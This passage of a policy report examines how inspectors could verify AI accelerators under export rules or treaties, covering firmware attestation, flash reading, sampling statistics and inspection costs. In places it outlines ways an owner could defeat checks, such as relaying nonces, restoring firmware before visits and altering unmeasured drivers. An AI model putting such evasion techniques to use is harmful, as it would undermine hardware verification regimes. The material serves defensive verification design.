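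The files are among a chip company's most valuable secrets. USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024) quotes Levi as expecting that X-ray imaging, reverse engineering and manufacturing a chip could one day "all be offered as a service". That prospect will make a chip company worry about what an inspector could do with a complete image of its best product, even without the files. Puschner's dataset is public, but its layouts are anonymized, and the chips in it are several generations old.

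No single company could supply everything, either. The memory stacks often come from a different company than the processor, and the server maker may design the board. To check a whole unit against its design, an inspector would need help from several firms, perhaps in several countries. A government that suspects a foreign accelerator may have no power to make any of them cooperate.

Reference units are easier to obtain than design files. Inspectors could pick them at random at the factory, seal them, and keep them for comparison. They would need new ones whenever the maker revised the die, the memory or the board, just as a parts laboratory wants a reference with a nearby date code. A maker that refused to share design files might agree to supply reference units, because it already sells the same accelerators to its customers.

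## How can an inspector detect swapped firmware?

An accelerator with altered firmware could pass every test in AS6171's default sequence. The tests examine a part's materials, structure and electrical behavior. An owner can alter the firmware, for example to leave entries out of a usage log, without changing the solder, the dies or the steady voltages at the contacts.

PJLA's checklist requires a laboratory that tests a programmable part to report whether the part arrived blank or programmed. This helps inspectors assess a memory chip sold as new, because stored data suggests previous use. But every working accelerator arrives with firmware installed, so the entry would be "programmed" whether the firmware was original or swapped.

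SAE's method for scoring test plans leaves out tampered parts, so a plan could get an excellent coverage score even if it had no chance of finding swapped firmware.

In 2022, Azarian listed "digital content assurance" as a proposal in the committee's subgroup on tampered parts, and checksum assurance as a possible future test, perhaps within the electrical method. A checksum is a short value computed from stored data, so a laboratory could check a part's contents by comparing its checksum with the maker's. Neither test is on the list of new and revised methods that Das presented in April 2026. The latest step he gave for the electrical method was a 2022 ballot to reaffirm it, so the committee had probably not added checksums. The planned revision may address firmware, but CALCE's outline of Azarian's June 2026 course on the updates still refers to the ten test methods published in 2016, none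 of which tests firmware.

### How a chip can report its own firmware

Computer makers instead use attestation, in which the device itself reports which firmware it is running. Stremlau recommended it to the 2026 counterfeit-parts symposium in *From Compliance Checklists to Cryptographic Evidence*, arguing that periodic inspections show a device's condition only at one moment and often miss sophisticated digital counterfeiting. He has an interest in attestation being adopted, because he represents the Trusted Computing Group, which writes standards for it, and Das's program lists his talk under NVIDIA.

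Attestation relies on hashes and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length value. If someone changes one character of the file, the value changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same value. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The device signs a message with a private key that never leaves it, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the message came from that device and that nobody has altered it.

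At the factory, the maker builds into the chip a small program that runs first at every start and that nobody can change afterward. The maker also gives the chip its own private key and issues a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine device.

In secure boot, the fixed program checks the maker's signature on the next layer of firmware when the chip starts, and runs that layer only if the signature is valid. That layer then checks the one after it. Before each layer runs, the chip also hashes it and stores the hash where later software can't overwrite it, a step called measurement. Secure boot blocks code that the maker never signed, and the measurements record which code the chip loaded.

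To get a report, an inspector sends the chip a nonce, a random number used only once. The chip signs the nonce together with its measurements and returns them. The inspector checks the certificate and the signature, confirms that the nonce matches the one sent, and compares the measurements with the values the maker publishes for genuine firmware.

Suppose an owner edits the firmware so that it stops logging. Secure boot should block it. If the owner gets past the signature check but the measurement still works, the edited code's hash won't match the expected one. The owner can't change the hash in the report without invalidating the report's signature. Sending a report saved before the edit won't work either, because it contains an old nonce.

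### What an NVIDIA GPU's report covers

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* describes the checks for two generations of its data-center GPUs, Ampere and Hopper. Hopper includes the H100, which Shavit used in his calculations, but NVIDIA now sells newer generations. The verifier, the software that evaluates the report, checks the nonce and the signature. It also checks that the certificates lead back to NVIDIA and that NVIDIA has not revoked them. It then fetches NVIDIA's reference files for the firmware and driver versions that the GPU reported and compares the GPU's measurements with them.

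The results also include the hardware model, a device identifier, whether secure boot is on, and the status of the GPU's debug facilities. Engineers use these facilities to examine a chip from the inside, so an inspector should be concerned if they are enabled.

A user on NVIDIA's developer forum altered the kernel driver, the program through which the host computer's operating system controls the GPU, and found that the measurements still matched NVIDIA's reference values (*What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*). A reply explained that the GPU signs measurements of its VBIOS (the start-up firmware stored on the GPU's board), its fuses (permanent settings in the chip), and the firmware that the driver loads into it. The kernel driver itself runs on the host, and NVIDIA's attestation does not check it directly. This explanation comes from a forum post, but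 it fits the user's experiment.

So if a rule depended on a location check or usage log in the kernel driver, an owner could remove the check or log and the GPU would still pass. The designers would need to put it in firmware that the GPU measures, or the inspector would need a separate attestation of the host. Intel's documentation describes the second arrangement, in which Intel's service verifies the host and NVIDIA's verifies the GPU.

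Other equipment in the data center has its own firmware. NVIDIA lists which parts of a switch tray (a unit that connects GPUs to one another) can attest. The table combines that list with the forum's account of the GPU.

| Component | Where its attestation comes from |
|---|---|
| GPU start-up firmware, fuses and driver-loaded firmware | The GPU |
| Kernel driver | Only the host computer, if it measures the driver |
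| Switch tray's management controller | A security chip paired with the controller |
| Switch tray's programmable logic chip | A security chip paired with the logic chip |
| Start-up firmware of the switch tray's processor | A security chip paired with the processor |
| Firmware of the switch chips | A security chip paired with the switches |
| Switch tray's bootloaders and some start-up settings | A separate module attached to the processor |

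NVIDIA publishes reference values for each of these security chips together with the component it protects. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* also lists several network adapters as devices that can attest. An inspector covering a whole installation would therefore have to collect and compare many reports. A component would not appear in any of them if it can't measure its own firmware and no other chip measures it.

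### Genuine firmware that is too old

The verifier looks up the reference values for whatever firmware version the GPU reports, so an old but genuine version should match its own reference file. An owner could therefore skip an update that adds logging or a license check and still pass the comparison.

The report includes the version numbers, so the inspector can prevent this by setting a minimum version and rejecting any report below it. NVIDIA could also revoke the certificate behind an old reference file, and the verifier checks for revoked certificates.

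### Reports from somewhere else

A valid report shows that a device with a genuine key responded to the inspector's nonce, but not that it was the device in front of the inspector. A smuggler with a dummy server in a warehouse could pass the nonce over the internet to the real server in another country and send back its reply.

To rule this out, the inspector can disconnect the unit from every network, ask for a fresh report through a direct cable, and compare the identifier in the report with the maker's sales record for that unit. The inspector can also look for identifiers that appear at two sites at the same time, because no two genuine units should have the same one. The inspector can check for duplicates remotely but has to visit the site to disconnect the unit.

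Even a direct report covers only the firmware loaded at the time, so an owner could restore the genuine version just for a scheduled visit. Requesting reports often and at unpredictable times would make this harder, because the owner would have to restart the units for each firmware change.

### Who vouches for the maker

NVIDIA issues the certificates, publishes the reference values and runs one of the services that check chips against those values. This is convenient for a government that trusts NVIDIA, but one that suspects the collusion Shavit describes would have little to check the firmware against, because NVIDIA could also publish reference values that match the altered firmware. The same problem arises if someone steals NVIDIA's signing keys.

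Outsiders can't easily examine the system. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) studied the Hopper mode that uses attestation, which protects a customer's data while the GPU is processing it. The paper describes proprietary technology, a complex architecture and a lack of public specifications as serious obstacles to analysis. The forum user also asked whether anyone could reproduce the measurements independently of the GPU, but the reply gave no method.

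For inspections under an international agreement, the maker could let inspectors from several countries read the firmware's source code, build it themselves and confirm that the hash matches the published value. They would still have to trust that the chip measures what the maker claims it measures. The maker may also resist sharing the source code, for the same reason it guards its design files.

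### When genuine units fail

Attestation checks for exact matches, so measurement noise doesn't cause false alarms as it does in electrical tests, but a legitimate change to the hardware can cause one. An NVIDIA advisory describes Hopper GPUs in which a repair feature had permanently switched off faulty memory channels. The GPUs continue to work normally, but the repair changes their measurements. Drivers older than version 550.127.05 don't recognize the change as valid, so attestation fails with a measurement mismatch error.

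If one GPU in 1,000 had this repair and an old driver, an inspector checking 100,000 units would get 100 failures from that cause, possibly more than from real tampering. The inspector should therefore have the owner update the driver and repeat the test before accusing anyone. NVIDIA also expects the two switch chips in a tray to run the same firmware except for short periods during updates, so a report taken during an update could look suspicious even without tampering.

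These alarms are easier to resolve than a strange texture on a package, because the verifier can list which measurements failed to match and the maker should know which repairs or versions would cause those mismatches.

### Reading the memory chip directly

An inspector can also copy the firmware without running any code on the GPU. The start-up firmware is in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. If the flash is a separate chip on the board, a technician can shut down the GPU, connect a reader to the chip's pins, copy the contents and hash them. The GPU doesn't have to sign anything, so this works even if its private key has leaked. A copy requested from a running GPU would be weaker evidence, because altered firmware could return a stored copy of the original.

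The inspector could get a reference copy of the firmware from the maker or from a sealed known-good unit of the same version. Comparing the whole memory might fail on unaltered units, since flash often also holds serial numbers, settings or error logs that differ between units. The inspector would need to know which regions should be identical. If the firmware is encrypted, the inspector may be able to compare the encrypted copies but can't tell from them what the code does.

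Reading the flash would miss the firmware that the driver loads into the GPU at start-up, because those files are on the host computer. The inspector could copy them too, but finding a genuine file on a disk doesn't show that the driver loaded it. Reading the flash also can't show what the unit ran last week if the owner has since restored the original firmware.

### Testing what the firmware does

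The inspector can test whether the firmware does what it is required to do. If it should record every large calculation, the inspector runs one and looks for it in the log. If it should limit how fast chips exchange data, the inspector tries to exceed the limit. These tests catch firmware from which the owner has removed a feature, but not firmware that detects the test and works as required until the test ends. Using a sample of the owner's ordinary work as the test would make it harder to detect.

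Timing is less direct. Suppose logging takes up 0.1 percent of a calculation's running time, and genuine units differ from one another by about 1 percent, measured as a standard deviation. Firmware without logging would make a unit faster by only a tenth of the normal variation, so the inspector could not tell from one unit. If the owner had changed every unit, the average over many units would reveal more. For a 95 percent chance of noticing the change, and a 5 percent chance of wrongly suspecting an honest owner, the number of units needed is:

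**n = (3.29 × 1 / 0.1)² ≈ 1,080**

The 3.29 is twice 1.645, the number of standard deviations that leaves 5 percent in one tail of a normal distribution. The calculation assumes that the inspector knows the average speed of untampered units under the same cooling and settings much more precisely than 0.1 percent. Such precision would be hard to achieve, so timing is better suited to detecting a relabeled older chip, where the difference in speed is large.

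Power measurements have a similar weakness. Azarian includes power behavior and heat among the signals that might expose a tampered part, but a small firmware change may affect them less than a warm room or a worn fan does.

| Check | What it examines | Main weakness | Work per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Firmware the chip measured as it loaded | Depends on the chip and the maker's keys | Automatic |
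| Reading the flash | Firmware stored on the board | Misses firmware loaded from the host | A technician stops the unit and connects a reader |
| Testing the function | Logging or limits during the test | Firmware may recognize the test | The unit stops its usual work |
| Timing and power | Side effects of the firmware | Normal variation hides small changes | The unit stops its usual work |

### Checking the hardware behind the report

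At one second per attestation report, a single computer could check 100,000 accelerators in about 28 hours. An inspector physically examining them at Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips a year would need a century. Attestation is therefore the only one of these checks that could practically cover every unit repeatedly.

However, Shavit warns that an owner with physical access may be able to defeat attestation, so inspectors would use the physical sample to check whether the hardware that signs the reports has been altered since it was made. They would draw units at random, including units whose reports had passed, and look for changes to the package, board and enclosure. They would also read the flash and compare its start-up firmware with the version in the signed report. If the report described the current release but the flash held something else, that would be strong evidence that the report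 was false, unless an update was waiting for a restart. The confidence this sample adds depends on its size and on how well the physical tests find tampering.

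## What would a sampled inspection of AI chips find, and at what cost?

Suppose an owner declares 10,000 Nvidia B300 accelerators in one data center, installed eight to a server in 1,250 servers. An inspector wants to know whether the owner has altered any of them. Like a parts laboratory, the inspector starts with a cheap check of every unit and runs destructive tests on very few.

### How many units to examine

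Let N be the number of declared units, K the number that the owner has altered, n the number that the inspector draws at random, and s the sensitivity of the test. An altered unit lands in the sample with probability n/N, and the test then flags it with probability s. The chance of catching at least one of the K altered units is close to:

**1 − (1 − s·n/N)^K**

The table gives the sample that the inspector needs for a 95 percent chance.

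| Altered units among 10,000 | Perfect test | Test with 65% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 295 | 455 |
| 10 (0.1%) | 2,590 | 3,980 |
| 1 | 9,500 | Not possible |

The 65 percent figure is only an illustration and is unrelated to AS6171's coverage target of the same size. Only trials with deliberately altered accelerators could provide a real figure. The last column assumes the test misses each altered unit independently. If the owner hides every alteration in the same way, a larger sample will hardly help.

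The number of units an owner would alter depends on the purpose. In Shavit's example, an owner who wants to go well past a limit of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days needs roughly 3,800 H100s for the forbidden part of the run. That would be 38 percent of this stock, and a random sample of seven units would include at least one altered unit more than 95 percent of the time. An owner who spread the work over a year would need about 314 H100s, and the inspector would have to draw 95 units for a similar chance of finding one. The B300 is faster, so the owner would need fewer of them and the inspector would need a somewhat larger sample.

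Other kinds of cheating involve far fewer units. A smuggler who has sold ten accelerators has to disguise only ten. An engineer learning how to extract a signing key might open just one, which random sampling would be very unlikely to find.

### What an accelerator and an hour of its time cost

Nvidia doesn't publish list prices for its data-center GPUs. *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a spring 2026 Reuters story in The Standard, put the American price of a server with eight B300s at about $550,000, or about $68,750 per accelerator including its share of the rest of the server. *WP*, The Insider's Russian-language summary of Washington Post reporting from November, cites a Brookings Institution analyst's estimate of $500,000 to $600,000 for a similar server.

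The example uses $68,750 per accelerator, but other figures differ a good deal. IntuitionLabs' *NVIDIA H100 Price 2026* (2025), a pricing guide updated in October 2026, gives $300,000 to $350,000 for Nvidia's own eight-B300 system, or about $38,000 to $44,000 per accelerator. In Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets*, an unnamed source puts a rack of 72 accelerators from the same generation at $6 million to $6.5 million, or $83,000 to $90,000 each. The true cost of destroying one accelerator could therefore be about half the example's figure, or a third more.

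Rental prices give a value for lost computing time. According to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*, the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand rate for a B300 to $9.50 an hour from October 1, 2026. An index quoted by IntuitionLabs was $6.71 on October 10. The example uses the higher rate.

The labor figures are rougher. The example allows two hours for a close look at each chip, the pace that Shavit's estimate implies. It assumes a combined rate of $300 an hour for an inspector and one of the owner's technicians. The other working times below are also assumptions.

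### Checking in layers

**Attesting all 10,000 units** takes less than three hours at one second per report. This layer costs $12,000, allowing 40 hours to set up the check and follow up failures, some of which will come from genuine units.

The inspector could also time the signed replies to check where the chips are. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a network of trusted servers at known places that would do this. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a reply comes back over fiber within one millisecond, the chip is at most 100 kilometers away. An owner can easily delay a reply but has much less room to speed one up. They warn that an owner could still use faster private connections to make a chip seem nearer, or take over one of the servers. They estimate that the network would cost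 $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The example leaves out this cost because the network would serve many sites.

In a close inspection of 295 units, the inspector reads each unit's identifier, times it on a known calculation, removes the heat sink, examines the board and copies the start-up firmware. At two hours per unit, the labor costs $177,000.

The technician has to stop a whole server to reach one accelerator. A random draw of 295 accelerators would involve about 266 servers, so more than 2,100 accelerators would stand idle. If each server stops for eight hours, the lost computing is worth about $162,000. The loss could be much larger during a large training run, because the remaining accelerators may have to wait for the missing ones. If all 10,000 were waiting, the owner would lose $95,000 an hour. To avoid this, the inspector could work between jobs or the owner could have spare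 servers ready.

Drawing 37 whole servers, which contain 296 accelerators, would be cheaper because only those servers would be idled. But an owner may well alter whole servers, since the accelerators in a server usually work on the same job. If the 100 altered units filled 12 or 13 servers, a sample of 37 servers would include one of them only about 31 percent of the time. A random draw of individual accelerators still has a 95 percent chance of including an altered one, however the owner has distributed them.

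The technician removes 45 of the 295 units, X-rays them and compares the images with those of a known-good unit. Curtiss-Wright's plan for ordinary parts also uses 45. With four hours of work per unit and another day of downtime for each server, the X-ray inspection costs about $136,000.

Tearing down three accelerators destroys them, which costs about $206,000. Forty hours of laboratory work on each would add $36,000. That is enough time to check the markings and general layout of the dies, but not to trace their circuits.

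| Layer | Units | Chance of including an altered unit if 1% are altered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | 10,000 | 100% | $12,000 |
| Close inspection | 295 | 95% | $339,000 |
| X-ray imaging | 45 | 36% | $136,000 |
| Teardown | 3 | 3% | $242,000 |
| **Total** | | | **$729,000** |

At $550,000 per server, the 10,000 accelerators are worth about $688 million, so the whole inspection costs around 0.1 percent of their value.

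The percentages apply only if the test can detect the alteration. Suppose the owner has altered 100 units. If each has an extra component on its board, the close inspection will probably find at least one. If the change is inside the board, where only X-rays show it, the inspector will probably miss it. If the change is visible only on an opened die, the inspector would miss it 97 times in 100. An owner who has extracted a key without leaving a mark would pass all four layers.

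The teardowns take $242,000, a third of the money. They are worth it mainly when the inspector distrusts the factory, since opening a single unit can expose a change made to every unit. If the inspector trusts the factory and worries only about the owner, the same money would pay for about 210 more close inspections. With ten altered units in the stock, that would raise the chance of drawing at least one of them from 26 to about 40 percent.

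### Destroying units or returning them

The next table compares the cost of closely inspecting a sample of accelerators and returning them to service with the value of the accelerators lost if the test destroyed them. The sample sizes are those that give a 95 percent chance of detection.

| Altered share and sensitivity | Sample | Inspect and return | Destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, perfect test | 295 | $0.3 million | $20 million |
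| 1%, 65% sensitivity | 455 | $0.5 million | $31 million |
| 0.1%, perfect test | 2,590 | $2.2 million | $178 million |
| 0.1%, 65% sensitivity | 3,980 | $3.1 million | $274 million |

Returning the inspected units instead of destroying them saves about $20 million in the easiest case. In the hardest, a destructive test would use up 40 percent of the stock, and no owner would agree to that. Laboratory fees would be extra. A nondestructive test can therefore be the better choice even if it catches fewer altered units than a teardown. One that caught only 10 percent of them would need a sample of 2,950 to reach 95 percent confidence in the easiest case, at a cost of roughly $2.5 million.

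Inspectors could also have the units sent to them. Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests, in which the US Commerce Department would name accelerators by serial number and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check the identifiers, look for swapped serial numbers or replicas, and send the units back. The main purpose is to check that the units are still in the country.

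Avellar and Grunewald argue that return requests would add little to the swapping that data centers already do. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 accelerators would replace about 45 a year. A few return requests would be a small addition, but 295 would equal more than six years of ordinary replacements.

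The cost depends on whether the owner has a spare to replace a unit while it is being inspected. If a unit were away for two weeks and its server couldn't run without it, the owner would lose about $25,500 in computing, or $7.5 million for 295 units. Avellar and Grunewald suggest keeping a reserve of accelerators to fill in. Twenty-five spares, worth $1.7 million, would let the inspector rotate all 295 units through a laboratory in about half a year, and the spares would still be usable afterward.

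The 45 units that fail each year could also provide cheap material for teardowns, since the owner is removing them anyway. But the owner decides which units have failed and could withhold an altered one. Teardowns of failed units could therefore reveal a change the factory made to every unit, but they would be weak evidence about the owner's behavior.

### An owner is not a dealer

The example uses the same layers and arithmetic as the parts standards, but a parts buyer has powers that a chip inspector lacks. The buyer owns the lot, chooses the laboratory, and can throw everything away on a suspicion. The seller also wants a profit, which limits how much work can go into a fake, since spending $50 to disguise a $2 chip would lose money.

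An AI chip inspector examines working equipment that belongs to someone else, possibly a government that might spend more on hiding an alteration than the accelerator is worth. These differences affect four things that parts laboratories rely on.

Three opened parts can represent a thousand if a dealer has treated them all alike, and dealers tend to do so because sanding and remarking are most profitable in bulk. But an owner hiding an alteration will change as few units as its purpose requires, and it knows which ones they are. The unaltered units will also differ from one another, since a large site probably contains several deliveries and board revisions as well as repaired units.

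The inspector can sort the stock by delivery and revision, so that harmless differences between groups don't look like tampering. But drawing a separate conclusion about each group takes a much larger sample. With five groups of 2,000, the inspector needs about 278 units from each, or 1,390 in total, for a 95 percent chance of catching tampering that affects 1 percent of the units in any given group. The same chance for the stock as a whole takes 295.

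The owner also learns which units the inspector wants. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that inspectors visit at random times and on short notice, name a random sample of units by identifier, and be given access to them by the data center. Short notice matters because some alterations are easy to undo. A return deadline of 24 to 48 hours makes it hard to bring an accelerator back from another country but leaves plenty of time to restore its original firmware. Return requests are therefore better for finding missing units than for detecting tampering.

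Splitting the sample across several visits would make alterations harder to hide, because the owner would have to hide them each time without knowing when the inspector was coming. If 1 percent of units are altered, a visit that examines 69 units has a 50 percent chance of including at least one altered unit. Four such visits in a year would examine 276 units in total and raise the chance to 94 percent, about the same as for one visit that examines 295.

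A government may not allow inspectors into every facility. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let sensitive facilities rely more on automated verification and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Governments probably wouldn't sign without this exception, but one that wanted to cheat could do so at one of those sites. Shipping sampled chips to a neutral laboratory, as Shavit suggests for owners who don't want inspectors inside, would avoid part of the problem.

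An AI chip inspector can get known-good units for comparison more easily than a parts buyer can, because B300s are still in production. But a parts buyer is the only one who has to trust the reference unit, while an inspector's must also convince the owner of the chips. If an American inspector accuses a foreign government based on a comparison with a unit from an American company, that government can say the company altered the unit.

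The two sides could reduce this risk by selecting and sealing the reference units together at the factory. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests inspecting chip factories to check that new chips follow agreed hardware rules, and the two sides could select the reference units during the same visits.

AS6171's more-likely-than-not threshold is reasonable for a buyer, because the worst result of a mistake is usually a long search for another source. An AI chip inspector, however, has to defend a finding to people who may not want to believe it, and the zero-acceptance rule makes mistakes likely.

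If the close inspection wrongly flags 1 percent of untouched units, an honest owner with 295 units in the sample would have about three flagged, and a 95 percent chance of at least one. If an owner had altered 1 percent of the stock and the test caught every altered unit in the sample, the inspector would flag about six. Both numbers vary by chance, so the inspector could not tell an honest owner from a cheater by the count alone.

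To keep the chance of accusing an honest owner below 5 percent, the false-alarm rate would have to be under about 1 in 5,750 units. Inspectors could achieve this by accusing an owner only when two different tests flag the same unit. If each test has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and the errors are independent, both will flag an untouched unit 1 time in 10,000, and the chance of a false accusation across the whole sample falls to about 3 percent. However, this rule would also miss more altered units. If each test catches 65 percent of them, both would catch only about 42 percent, so the sample would have to grow from 455 to about 700.

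A buyer who finds a counterfeit part can reject the lot, quarantine the suspect parts and report the supplier. An AI chip inspector can't reject 10,000 accelerators that the owner is using, and may need permission even to keep the flagged chip.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that a late return or signs of tampering lead to further investigation or an on-site audit, with penalties only after the authorities confirm a violation. The obvious follow-up is to examine the other accelerators in the same server or delivery, and any units that the same technician repaired. Examining all 10,000 accelerators at two hours each would take ten inspectors a year and cost about $6 million in labor.

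Responding to a suspicious chip can cost far more than the inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require AI hardware to be switched off when verification can't provide enough assurance that nobody is using it for prohibited work. Switching off this site would cost about $2.3 million a day, three times the price of the whole inspection, so an inspector should hesitate to recommend a shutdown over one strange solder joint. It would be much cheaper to buy the flagged accelerator from the owner for $68,750 and send it to a laboratory that both sides accept.

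The inspector has one advantage over the parts buyer. A dealer who refuses to let a buyer test a lot merely loses the sale, but under an agreement that gives inspectors a right to examine the sample, a refusal is itself a sign of a violation, as Shavit notes.

### What makes accelerators easier

AI chips are also easier to check than other electronic parts in some ways. A leading accelerator comes from one of a few companies and has its own serial number and a key that the maker can recognize, while an obsolete amplifier may have passed through brokers in several countries and have only a date code that it shares with thousands of others.

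The maker may soon know more about the rest of the server, too. Tom's Hardware describes reports that Nvidia intends to supply its Vera Rubin systems as finished trays with processors, memory, networking and cooling installed. These trays could account for about 90 percent of a server's cost, and server companies would no longer design their own boards for these systems. An inspector would then have fewer board designs to check and could get most of the reference information from Nvidia, but the inspection would also depend more on Nvidia's honesty.

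Tracing of AI chips is still incomplete. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server builders, distributors and a large network of small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald point out that American export filings record cumulative shipments rather than what a site holds today. They propose a central registry of serial numbers and owners, which would also reveal when the same serial number appears in two places, but they doubt that every foreign government and reseller would cooperate. Some foreign data centers approved under a special export program already have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

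A complete registry of accelerators would do more against clones, dummies and smuggling than any physical test could. But it would record only how a unit reached its owner, who could alter it afterward. If the owner disabled a usage log on a genuine, correctly registered B300, the registry entry would remain accurate, so the inspector would still need attestation and the physical sample.

The high price of AI chips also makes careful testing affordable. In an example from the distributor AERI, testing 100 parts worth $200 would have cost eight times their price. In the accelerator example, a close inspection costs about $1,150 per unit, including lost computing, or 1.7 percent of the unit's price. Smuggling is a further reason to spend the money. According to The Insider, dealers at an electronics market in Shenzhen were asking $3 million or more in November for a server with eight B300s.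 A smuggler who diverted 13 servers from this site and got that price would take in about $32 million more than the servers cost in the United States, over 40 times the cost of the inspection. These are asking prices, and the number of buyers who pay them is unknown.

A shortage of trained inspectors may limit inspections more than money does. The same article reports that the US Commerce Department approved the sale of almost 580,000 Nvidia chips to Chinese companies early in 2026. If inspectors treated those chips as 58 stocks of 10,000 and examined 295 from each, one round would take about 17 inspector-years. Examining every chip would take 580 inspectors a full year, more than twice as many inspectors as the IAEA had in 2021.
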